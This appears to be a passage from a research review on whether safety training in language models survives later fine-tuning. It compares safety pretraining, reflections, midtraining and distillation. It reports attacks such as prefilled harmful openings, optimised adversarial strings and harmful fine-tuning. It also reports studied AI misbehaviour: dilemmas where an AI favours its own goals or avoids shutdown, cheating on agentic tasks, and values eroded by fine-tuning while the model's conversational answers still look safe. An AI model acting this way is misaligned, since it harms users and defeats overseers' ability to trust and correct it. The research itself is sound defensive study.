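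The hypothesis is too strong if it means that filtering has no effect on propensities. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the model trained on clean data was less toxic until a safeguard was applied. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that pretraining can't shape propensities. SafeLM's base model complied with harmful requests less often than the standard one, and the difference remained after further training on mathematics. In that work, removing harmful text failed on its own, and adding text that shows the desired behaviour worked better.

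The contrast between knowledge and propensities also rests on experiments that differ in several other ways, any of which could account for some of the gap. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no refusal training, and were tested mainly with multiple-choice questions. The models in the appendix had 1.7 billion parameters, had already learned to refuse, and had to write full answers. The attack on the biology models taught a subject from research papers, while the attack on the appendix models taught compliance from examples.

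A cleaner test would pretrain models of the same size on four corpora: one unfiltered, one with hazardous biology filtered out, one with generally harmful text filtered out, and one with both filtered out. All four models would then receive the same safety training and the same harmful fine-tuning. The grading form that O'Brien and colleagues used already has separate items for refusal, correctness and specificity. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning should make all four models equally willing to answer questions about dangerous biology, but the two pretrained without hazardous biology should get the answers wrong.

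## The same kind of safety training at different stages

Filtering and rewriting change what a model reads. To find out whether timing also matters, researchers have to give models similar safety training at different stages. Several groups have done this, but in most of their experiments the amount of safety training changes along with the stage.

### Feedback throughout pretraining or only at the end

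The earliest comparison, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), used models with only 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code for one unwanted feature: offensive language, personal information or badly formatted Python. The researchers got the best overall results by putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of text, and later having the model continue from the "good" marker. The model could therefore learn from bad text without producing it by default.

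The late version started with an ordinary model, either halfway or nine tenths of the way through its training, and used the marked text for the rest of the run. The data and its order stayed the same. With feedback throughout, the models wrote about 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters. The figure rose to 1.8 with feedback in the second half only and 2.3 with feedback in the last tenth only. The early version also stood up better to an automated search for prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour.

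Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. Their design cannot separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, because the model with feedback from the start received two to eleven times as much of it as the models that got it later. They also did not test whether the good behaviour survived later fine-tuning.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

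Sam and colleagues ran that test on larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters. They introduced the material from *Safety Pretraining* at the start of the run for one model, after 20% of the run for another, and after 60% for a third. They trained a fourth model only on text rated safe, without that material.

With ordinary decoding, the base models were safest when safety training started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting in the middle also gave the best results after instruction tuning. But after further training on GSM8K, starting at 0% or 20% worked best.

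The model that started at 60% was among the safest until the mathematics training, and then fell behind. This is the study's most direct evidence about durability. According to the paper's abstract, however, starts between 20% and 60% give the strongest robustness, and the benefit is clearest after harmless fine-tuning.

A model that starts safety training later also sees less safety material and spends longer on safe-only text first, so no comparison among these models can isolate the effect of timing.

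| Start | Safe-only text | Text that includes safety material | Average of seven general tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 billion tokens | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 600 billion tokens | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The first three models all trained on the safety material during the last 240 billion tokens, but they differ in how long they had been training on it by then. The lateness and volume explanations both predict that the model that started at 60% will lose its safety most easily, so the result supports them equally.

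The main evidence for Sam and colleagues' view that timing itself matters is that introducing safety text 20% of the way through pretraining worked as well as introducing it at the start, or better. They suspect that very early safety text interferes with basic learning, but the difference could also be chance. Their error bars come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeated pretraining runs.

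Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell by more than half between the 0% and 60% starts, which suggests that the safe-only period itself weakens general knowledge. Sam and colleagues attribute the better scores of the earlier starts to the quality of the synthetic text. Another possible reason is that safe-only text leaves out the facts in the flagged pages, while the rewritten pages put many of them back.

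With SafeBeam, which discards drafts the model itself rates as likely to be harmful, starting the safety material at 0% worked best in the base model, after instruction tuning and after the mathematics training. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations also separated safe from unsafe text better when the material started earlier, especially when it included the harm markers. Again, this could be due either to more training on the markers or to earlier training on them.

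Sam and colleagues also attacked each model with automatically optimised strings of text. Under ordinary decoding, the timing of safety training made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted these attacks. Under SafeBeam, the models whose safety training started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining resisted much better than the other two. The researchers call this surprising because SafeBeam otherwise worked so well with the earliest start.

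### Safety checks inside the text

A more direct way to compare stages is to put the same exercise into pretraining, post-training, both or neither. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Safe Data*, with a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to judge each segment, and inserted the verdict after it. The verdict was either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. They added an end-of-text marker after every unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop there. In post-training, they inserted the same kind of verdicts into the example answers and added a verdict on the request before each answer.

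SafeLM's harm markers appear at random places in unsafe text, whereas these verdicts always come straight after the passage they refer to. This lets the model check its own answer as it writes, with no special decoding method.

Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned them on a public set of instructions that included safety examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests with which each model complied under attack. One attack supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, and the others add an optimised string to requests from two standard sets.

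| Stages with reflections | Supplied opening | Optimised string, DirectHarm4 | Optimised string, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Reflections in post-training produced most of the safety improvement. Reflections in pretraining helped only when post-training also included them. Otherwise, the model was no safer than one trained without reflections.

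The base model had learned the habit, though. Before any post-training, the model with reflections complied with 2.9% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary base model. It had practised hundreds of millions of times, at about one verdict per 100 words. Yet a comparatively short round of fine-tuning without reflections removed the benefit, at least under these attacks, so neither starting early nor practising so much protected the habit. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between web documents and conversations.

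The model with reflections in both stages did better than the one with reflections only in post-training, so some effect of the pretraining reflections did remain. It also recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80%, with slightly more false alarms. This fits the earlier suggestion, drawn from the work of Jain and colleagues, that safety text in pretraining may help mainly by giving later safety training a better starting point.

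That advantage may shrink in larger models. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison at four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Models trained with reflections in both stages were the safest at every size, but those trained with reflections only in post-training improved quickly with size at recognising unsafe text.

### Fine-tuning the models with reflections

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K or on harmful requests with harmful answers. They assumed that a company keeps the weights private and lets customers fine-tune through its own service, so the company can add protections. They mixed about 30 of each model's original post-training examples into the new data and, for the model with reflections, also began every answer with the marker that opens a reflection.

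With this protection, the model with reflections in both stages complied with 0% of harmful requests after the mathematics training and 7% after the harmful training. After the harmful training, the ordinary model and SafeLM both complied with more than 75%, and SafeLM still complied with more than 60% when it used SafeBeam.

The model with reflections only in post-training also stayed safe after the mathematics training. Under harmful training it soon stopped reflecting, while the model with reflections in both stages kept reflecting. This is evidence that pretraining made the behaviour more durable, but the model with reflections in both stages had also been trained on far more of them. Li and colleagues did not train a model on the same number of reflections at a later stage, which would have separated the effect of stage from that of amount. They suggest that including reflections only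 in the last part of pretraining might keep much of the benefit, but they did not test this.

Without the two protections, compliance rose to 20.75% after training on mathematics and 79.5% after harmful training. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove both protections, so the method would do little to stop a determined attacker. Supplying the opening marker of a reflection resembles the experiment by Guo and colleagues in which an apologetic opening restored refusals. Both results suggest that the model could still behave safely but had become less likely to start doing so.

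Li and colleagues also tried adding a short hint to each verdict about how the next passage would follow from the last. With a supplied harmful opening, compliance fell to 0.3%, but it rose to 33.5% after mathematics training without reflections in the data. The hints therefore improved resistance to prompts but did not make the safeguard durable. This is only weak evidence against the narrowness explanation, because the hints describe what comes next in the document and need not explain why something is harmful.

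### A synthetic world with known dangers

With real web text, it is hard to know what a model could work out from harmless documents. Li and colleagues therefore built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial set of medical facts. It contains 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 outcomes, some safe and some unsafe. There are 20,000 links from a single compound to an outcome and 6,000 from a pair of compounds. Templates turn these links into sentences, which fall into four groups:

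- A compound causes a safe outcome, such as lower blood pressure.
- A compound causes an unsafe outcome, such as heart failure.
- A safe outcome has a certain compound as its cause.
- An unsafe outcome has a certain compound as its cause.

Only the last group counts as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to injure another person. The second group describes side effects, which patients and doctors have good reason to ask about.

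The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, then taught them to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones. All the models refused direct harmful requests. The researchers then attacked the models by writing the start of the answer for them or by fine-tuning them on harmless data. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named a correct compound.

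| Pretraining data | ASR with a supplied opening | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All sentences about unsafe outcomes removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful sentences removed, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The training data for the model in the first row had no sentences that went from an unsafe outcome to its cause. It did include the fact that a certain compound causes heart failure, along with examples that went from safe outcomes back to their causes. By combining the two, the model could answer many harmful questions. This supports the idea from the previous section that filtering works only if the model cannot assemble the unwanted behaviour from the remaining data.

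Rewriting did worse than deletion. A likely reason is that the model can still learn which combination is dangerous from a warning about it. However, the rewriting in this experiment followed fixed templates and was much cruder than that used for SafeLM.

Removing every sentence about unsafe outcomes solved the safety problem but cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues say the model was left with too little data to answer safe questions well. The drop may have a simpler explanation. According to their appendix, the accuracy score includes questions about harmful side effects, and the filter had deleted those facts. If the three kinds of ordinary question count equally, failing all the side-effect questions could lower accuracy by about 24 points, more than the 19.6 points lost. The filter may therefore have done little damage to the rest of the model's knowledge,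 though it would still be a poor filter for a medical assistant.

With reflections, accuracy was 75.0%, so the model could still link unsafe outcomes to their causes, yet its ASR after fine-tuning was 2.2%. This counts against the strict claim that safety lasts only if the model never acquires the harmful capability. But the result depends on how hard a test the fine-tuning was, and the paper describes the fine-tuning data in two ways: as questions that go from safe outcomes back to their causes, and as new pairs of compounds and their effects. The questions about causes would be the harder test, because they train the model in the same step that safety training had taught it to refuse when the outcome is unsafe.

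MedSafetyWorld also compares the two stages. When an attacker forged a "Safe" verdict at the start of the answer, the model that had seen reflections only in post-training gave the harmful answer 44.2% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the model that had also seen them in pretraining. In a harder version of the world, with an extra step between compounds and outcomes, the figures were 64.2% and 16.8%.

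### Safety training just before post-training

*Safety Mid-Training* adds safety data between pretraining and post-training, whereas reflections ran through all of pretraining. It uses only about 200 million tokens. The experiments started with finished base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary. For each prompt, the base model wrote a structured document setting out the goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond, and then wrote a reasoned answer. A larger model discarded poor examples, and the base model was trained on the rest.

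Before any post-training, this lowered the average ASR from 30.4% to 8.4% in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 34.1% to 6.6% in the 4-billion one and from 25.4% to 4.9% in the 8-billion one. After fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples, the models largely kept their safety and had a lower ASR than models that had received only post-training. They also did better than models trained with the recipes from *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining*. Reinforcement learning on general tasks, with no reward for safety, also left much of the safety in place.

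The small amount of data counts against the volume explanation. The whole set, including the ordinary tasks, is about a tenth of the 2 billion safety tokens estimated earlier for Olmo 3's post-training. The two model families are too different for a strict comparison, but safety data evidently doesn't have to be a large share of the training data for safety to survive harmless fine-tuning.

The results do not clearly favour an earlier stage either, because this midtraining is much like post-training. Half of the records are conversations in the model's chat format, with a request, some reasoning and an answer. The smallest Qwen model's average score on general tasks nearly doubled, from 29.8% to 58.6%, which suggests it was learning to answer questions as well as to stay safe. The content of the examples, which includes reasoning about consequences, may matter more than whether the stage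 is called midtraining or post-training.

### Passing SafeLM's safety to an ordinary model

*Can Native Safety Travel?* adds safety later still, by training an ordinary model to match SafeLM's predictions on text that the ordinary model writes itself. The teacher is SafeLM's base model, the student is SmolLM2-1.7B, and the prompts come from SafeLM's safety corpus. If $x$ is a prompt and $\hat y$ the student's continuation, the training minimises

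$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\ \hat y\sim\pi_{\text{student}}}\left[\sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<l})\big)\right]$$

This makes up 70% of the training objective, and the other 30% is ordinary training on the same instruction and safety data that the comparison models received. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K. The table gives the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests, and the average score on four general tests before the mathematics training.

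| Model | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 taught by a post-trained teacher, on its own answers | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2 taught by SafeLM, on SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 taught by SafeLM, on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

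The student trained on its own answers with SafeLM as the teacher lost much less safety during the mathematics training than the other students did. The two control students were also very safe before that training, so a low initial ASR did not predict that safety would last. Both the choice of teacher and the use of the student's own answers mattered.

The researchers explain this by comparing the probabilities that the models give to harmful words. Ordinary safety post-training hardly changed these probabilities at the places where the original model would have written such words. SafeLM gave the words much lower probabilities, as did the student trained on its own answers. A student trained only on SafeLM's answers rarely reaches the dangerous passages that it would write itself, so it gets little practice at changing course. Qi and colleagues similarly found that ordinary safety training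 changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer.

The training objective has the same form as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, with a safer model as the reference, so the KL explanation would predict some benefit. But the student with a post-trained teacher became no more durable, even though it used the same kind of objective and its teacher also behaved safely. Being close to a model that merely refuses harmful requests was therefore not enough to make the student's safety more durable.

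The method also helped larger models from another family, though less. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was 11.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 18.7% with safety post-training alone, and 11.9% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 16.7%. On one of the four sets of requests, Llama-3-8B did worse than the comparison model.

After fine-tuning on GSM8K, SafeLM's ASR is 0.8% here, whereas Maini and colleagues reported 23.0% without SafeBeam. The fine-tuning here was probably gentler, since it used half the learning rate that Sam and colleagues used on the same mathematics problems. The models also always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling. The researchers attribute SafeLM's low general scores to safety pretraining, but Maini and colleagues' own standard model scored about as badly, so the difference from SmolLM2 probably has more to do with the rest of SafeLM's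 training.

### What a late success leaves of the early advantage

These results refute the claim that a model must itself learn safety early, but some model may still have to learn it early to teach others. Testing this would require a teacher trained on SafeLM's corpus only after ordinary pretraining. The post-trained teacher in this experiment does not settle this question because it was trained on a much narrower set of safety examples.

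The student also did not inherit all of SafeLM's resistance to harmful data. The researchers replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on a different set of harmful requests. With no harmful data, ASR was 21.4% for the student and 38.4% for the model with ordinary safety post-training. With 10% harmful data, it was 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% onwards there was no real difference between the two models. SafeLM's ASR was only 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%.

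SafeLM's advantage under harmful fine-tuning is the best evidence in this group of experiments that something about safety pretraining is hard to add later. The advantage could come from starting safety training early, from using much more safety text, or from SafeLM being less capable in general, which may also make it slower to learn harmful behaviour. The advantage is also limited, because SafeLM's ASR rose above 75% when Li and colleagues trained it on harmful examples, even with about 30 of its own post-training examples mixed in.

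### Lateness and volume

These experiments are evidence against the strict form of the lateness explanation. Reflections learned throughout pretraining stopped helping when post-training left them out, and distillation at the very end of training produced a more durable safeguard than ordinary safety training. Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI changed base models more when added late, which is also evidence against the explanation, although their finding does not concern durability.

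The evidence supports the claim that safety training lasts longer when it starts early and continues to the end than when it happens only at the end. The volume explanation accounts for this equally well, because in every such comparison the model that started early also received more safety training.

Volume cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the distillation experiment, SmolLM2's ordinary pretraining stayed the same and all the students received a small amount of late training, but their ASR after GSM8K ranged from 5.2% to 15.8%, depending on the teacher and the choice of text. In that experiment and in *Safety Mid-Training*, the late training that worked used text the model had written itself. This may be an important part of the narrowness explanation, because examples written by people or another model may miss the places where a particular model is likely to go wrong. Neither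 study was designed to test that idea across stages.

None of these studies includes a model trained on safety text only early in pretraining, which would best separate the effect of safety training's timing from the effect of its volume. Sam and colleagues pretrained each of their models on 32 H100 chips for six or seven days, so adding such a model would have taken about 5,000 more GPU-hours.

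## Documents about AI behaviour and what later training does to them

Developers want an assistant to refuse harmful requests, but also to be honest, accept correction and not gather power for itself. The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that do the opposite, from science fiction to research papers on deception. Tice and colleagues tested whether such writing affects how a model behaves. A model trained mainly on text about treacherous AIs, and then trained to identify itself as an AI, may predict treacherous behaviour from itself. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. Their study also bears on whether safety training is shallow because it comes late or because there is too little of it, since they added similar documents at three points in training and used the same amount at two of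 them.

### Stories about good and bad AIs

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma for an AI and offering two courses of action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the AI's own. The bad option always brings some advantage, such as more resources or a lower risk of shutdown. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, podcasts and blog posts about AI safety, and 1,503 on a textbook.

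For each article question, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar position behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents took the form of news reports, research papers, lectures and film plots, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers had none written for the textbook questions, to test whether the effect carried over to new dilemmas.

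They then compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data, and one on data filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were each trained on ordinary data plus one set of the new documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
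|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, much as Maini and colleagues found with harmful requests. The bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

In this simple test, a model chooses between two letters. Its choices show which behaviour it expects of an AI, but not what it would do with real tools and a real opportunity to misbehave. The right answers are also obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

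The effect also depended on how closely the documents matched the test. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest this may be because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because a model of this size cannot apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions.

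### After post-training

All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs, both of which included safety examples. The researchers tested the finished models with several system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. When the system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model given good examples chose it 9% of the time.

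They also added the documents later in training for some versions. One version was trained on them only during midtraining. Another was trained on them only in an extra run of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of it synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data. The paper calls this run the final 1% of base model training, though it is nearer 0.2%. The table gives the share of bad choices on the article questions.

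| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, prompt asking for good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good AIs, final run only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
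| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad AIs, final run only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

The advantage of the good documents clearly survived post-training, but the comparison overstates it. Post-training did little for the ordinary model because its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking, a mismatch that Tice and colleagues point out. They also tested two finished models from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% without a system prompt and 13.3% with the one asking for good behaviour. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, scored 17.3% and 7.7%. Neither can have trained on the documents, because Olmo 3 models helped to write them. A stronger but otherwise ordinary training pipeline can therefore reach about the same scores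 without the documents.

Training on the documents modestly lowered average scores on seven general tests, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The score fell most for the model trained on good documents throughout.

### Order or content

A reader of an early draft objected that the effect might have lasted because of the documents' content rather than their place in training. The reader proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same number of the same documents, then giving it the usual post-training, and thought the effect was about as likely as not to last equally well. The researchers replied that they wanted to run such comparisons. They also said that adding the documents early has a practical benefit, because developers may want to keep the last steps of training for improving capabilities.

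Training a model on the good documents only in the final run comes close to the proposed experiment. When the system prompt asked for good behaviour, this model ended at 9.4%, against 9.3% for the model trained on the good documents throughout. Without a system prompt, it was only 2 points worse than that model. It used about a tenth of the synthetic data. Most of the lasting benefit therefore did not depend on starting early.

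The two late versions allow a stricter comparison, since both used the same 500 million tokens. If safety training is shallow because it comes late, the documents' effect should last longer when they come in midtraining than when they come at the very end. But the midtraining version made more bad choices than the final-run version (24.2% against 15.2%). However, the documents made up half of all tokens in the final run and only 1% in midtraining. And when the researchers repeated the comparison on models pretrained without discussion of AI, the difference almost disappeared under the prompt asking for good behaviour (12.6% against 12.4%).

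One result does favour the early start. Post-training raised the rate of bad choices in all three models with good documents, but it did so least in the model that had them throughout. The fair comparison uses the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", because the base models had also been told that they were AIs. With that prompt, the rate rose by 3 points in the model with documents throughout and by about 14 points in each of the other two. The late documents had a stronger effect at first but lost more of it, so with longer post-training the model with the early start might have ended up with the lowest rate. However, that model also read eleven times as many synthetic tokens, and this greater volume could explain its stability just as well.

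The documents about bad AIs fit neither explanation. A model trained on them throughout behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model, while one trained on a tenth as many at the end behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest, as Li, Chen and colleagues did for toxic text, that a model with a clear concept of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. However, the first model's rate of bad choices had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, although the share of documents about bad AIs had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this fall. Each version was trained only once, and the paper's error estimates reflect only differences in how the questions were worded, so the result could be due to chance.

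### More fine-tuning, harmless and harmful

If elasticity is real, further training on harmless data should move a model back towards its behaviour before post-training. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' rates of bad choices stayed about where post-training had left them, whatever the models had read in pretraining. An early draft of the paper had reported that the ordinary model returned to its rate from before post-training, but the researchers withdrew that finding after a run with more data and a slightly different mixture did not show it.

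This is evidence against elasticity, but not strong evidence, because the models had so little change to reverse. When told that it was an AI, the ordinary model chose the bad option 44.7% of the time before post-training and 41.0% afterwards, so a complete return would have moved its rate by less than 4 points. Safety training had changed the standard model of Maini and colleagues far more, and mathematics training undid most of that change. The model trained on good documents only in the final run would provide a better test, since post-training moved its rate from 0.9% to 14.4%.

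The fine-tuning data was also familiar to the models. Midtraining had already included the multiple-choice questions, and the programming examples came from the same family of datasets as the post-training data. Less familiar data might have changed the models more.

When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, the good documents gave no protection. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving dangerous advice or expressing a wish for power. Many examples of AIs behaving well can evidently shape what a model does by default without making it resist harmful training.

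### The Charter and the Coin

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of resistance under tighter control in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world of sea trade in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. The clerk can act on either of two motives. One is to follow the Charter, a set of rules that never mentions money. Under these rules, the clerk gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest recent assignments, with further rules for breaking ties. The other motive, called Coin, is to pick the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, a model cannot have learned its rules in pretraining.

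Training had three steps:

1. The researchers midtrained a base model on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, on documents about clerks who minimise cost, or on unrelated text as a control. They mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary training data.
2. They taught the model to follow instructions, using about 100 million tokens of conversations.
3. They fine-tuned it, using LoRA, on 8,192 sample assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice.

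They then tested the model on assignments where the motives conflict. The fine-tuning examples fit either motive, so they can't explain a preference for one over the other. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), made the Charter's choice 90% of the time after midtraining on 190 million tokens of Charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the same amount of Coin documents. The control model made the Charter's choice 37% of the time and chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time. Midtraining therefore determined which motive the model usually followed.

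The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with assignments in which the motives conflict and the clerk picks the cheapest crew. The Charter model's rate of Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%.

Part of this apparently complete collapse is reasonable. The other 8,028 examples are neutral, so the 164 are the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive to follow, and all of them favour the same one. Baines and colleagues also tried a balanced mixture, in which 10% of the examples favoured each motive and the rest were neutral. Midtraining should then have decided between the motives, but most of its effect still disappeared.

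Comparison with the control model gives a better measure of the remaining effect. With the same 164 examples, the control model followed the Charter only 5% of the time, so midtraining still made some difference. The Charter documents multiplied the odds of a Charter choice by about 15 before the conflicting examples and by about 3 afterwards.

The Coin documents kept much more of their effect in this model. When the researchers replaced 164 neutral examples with ones that favoured the Charter, the Coin model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control. This 37-point lead was the same as before the replacement. The researchers describe this as the only significant resistance in their experiments. An existing preference for low prices does not explain the difference from the Gemma models, because their controls also leaned towards the cheapest crew, most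 of them more strongly than the GLM-4.5-Air control.

Conversation did not reveal the damage. The Charter models trained with and without the 164 conflicting examples answered questions about the rules equally well, recited them equally often, and expressed the same preference for fairness over profit, for example when asked which of two suppliers should get an order if a fairness policy favoured one and the other was cheaper. A developer who relied on questions like this would have concluded that both models were safe. When they had to make real assignments, the model trained with the conflicting examples followed the Charter less and less as doing so became more expensive, while price hardly affected the other model. Only giving a Charter model the full text of the rules helped, while reminding it that it was an AI dispatcher or telling it to follow the Charter by name did not.

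### Rules that appear only in the documents

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will meet. One hope for midtraining is that documents describing a whole set of principles will guide the model in situations the demonstrations don't cover. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that openly followed the Charter but involved only five of its seven deciding rules. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents.

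All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, including the control models trained on no documents about the Charter. On the two rules left out of the demonstrations, midtraining raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Even these gains depended partly on worked examples in the documents. About half of the documents contained a worked example of a particular assignment, and the rest described the rules in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with an equal amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. They also trained a smaller Gemma model on documents without worked examples of any rule, then fine-tuned it on neutral assignments. Midtraining had raised this model's rate of Charter choices from 22% to 65% with the usual documents,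 but the rate reached only 37% with description alone.

Richer text did not substitute for demonstrations here, even when the amount was the same, which bears on the explanation that safety training is shallow because its examples are too narrow. The Charter is a hard case, though, because its tie-breaking rules are mostly arbitrary. A reader who understands the purpose of honesty can work out what it requires in a new situation, but could not work out from understanding alone that the crew with more deferrals this quarter comes before the one with a lower registry rank.

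Experiments with an invented programming language gave a similar result. "Python 4" ends every line with two semicolons and has other odd rules, eight of which the researchers measured. After midtraining models on documents about the language, they fine-tuned them on solutions that used four of the rules. The models then used those four more often but the other four less, even though none of the fine-tuning data contradicted the other four. In the largest model, the rate for the other four fell from 75% to 50% after 1,024 examples, and in the smallest it fell from 48% to 9%.

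### Reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning in these experiments had so far shown models the right answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, could affect what the model learned earlier in a different way. Baines and colleagues tested this on a newer Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. They midtrained its base version on the Charter, added the resulting change in weights to Google's finished model, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on neutral assignments, where acting on either motive earns the reward.

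When the model learned from sample answers, the Charter documents raised its rate of Charter choices by 34 points according to the paper's text, or 20 according to its full results table. With reinforcement learning and no written-out reasoning, the difference from the control was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, midtraining gave a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. It could still reproduce the rules, but reinforcement learning had done little to connect them to its decisions.

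OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger test. It used a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and about 340 million tokens of documents from Tice and colleagues. One version was trained on documents about good AIs, one on documents about bad AIs, and one skipped this step. All three then went through reasoning post-training, with supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

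They tested the models in three settings:

- On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions still came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study and all three scored much better.
- In conversation, the versions that had read about good and bad AIs behaved about equally well in most tests, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither.
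- When the models acted as agents, with chances to cheat on programming tasks or break rules secretly, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make AI misconduct more prominent in the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. Tice and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own odd result with documents about bad AIs.

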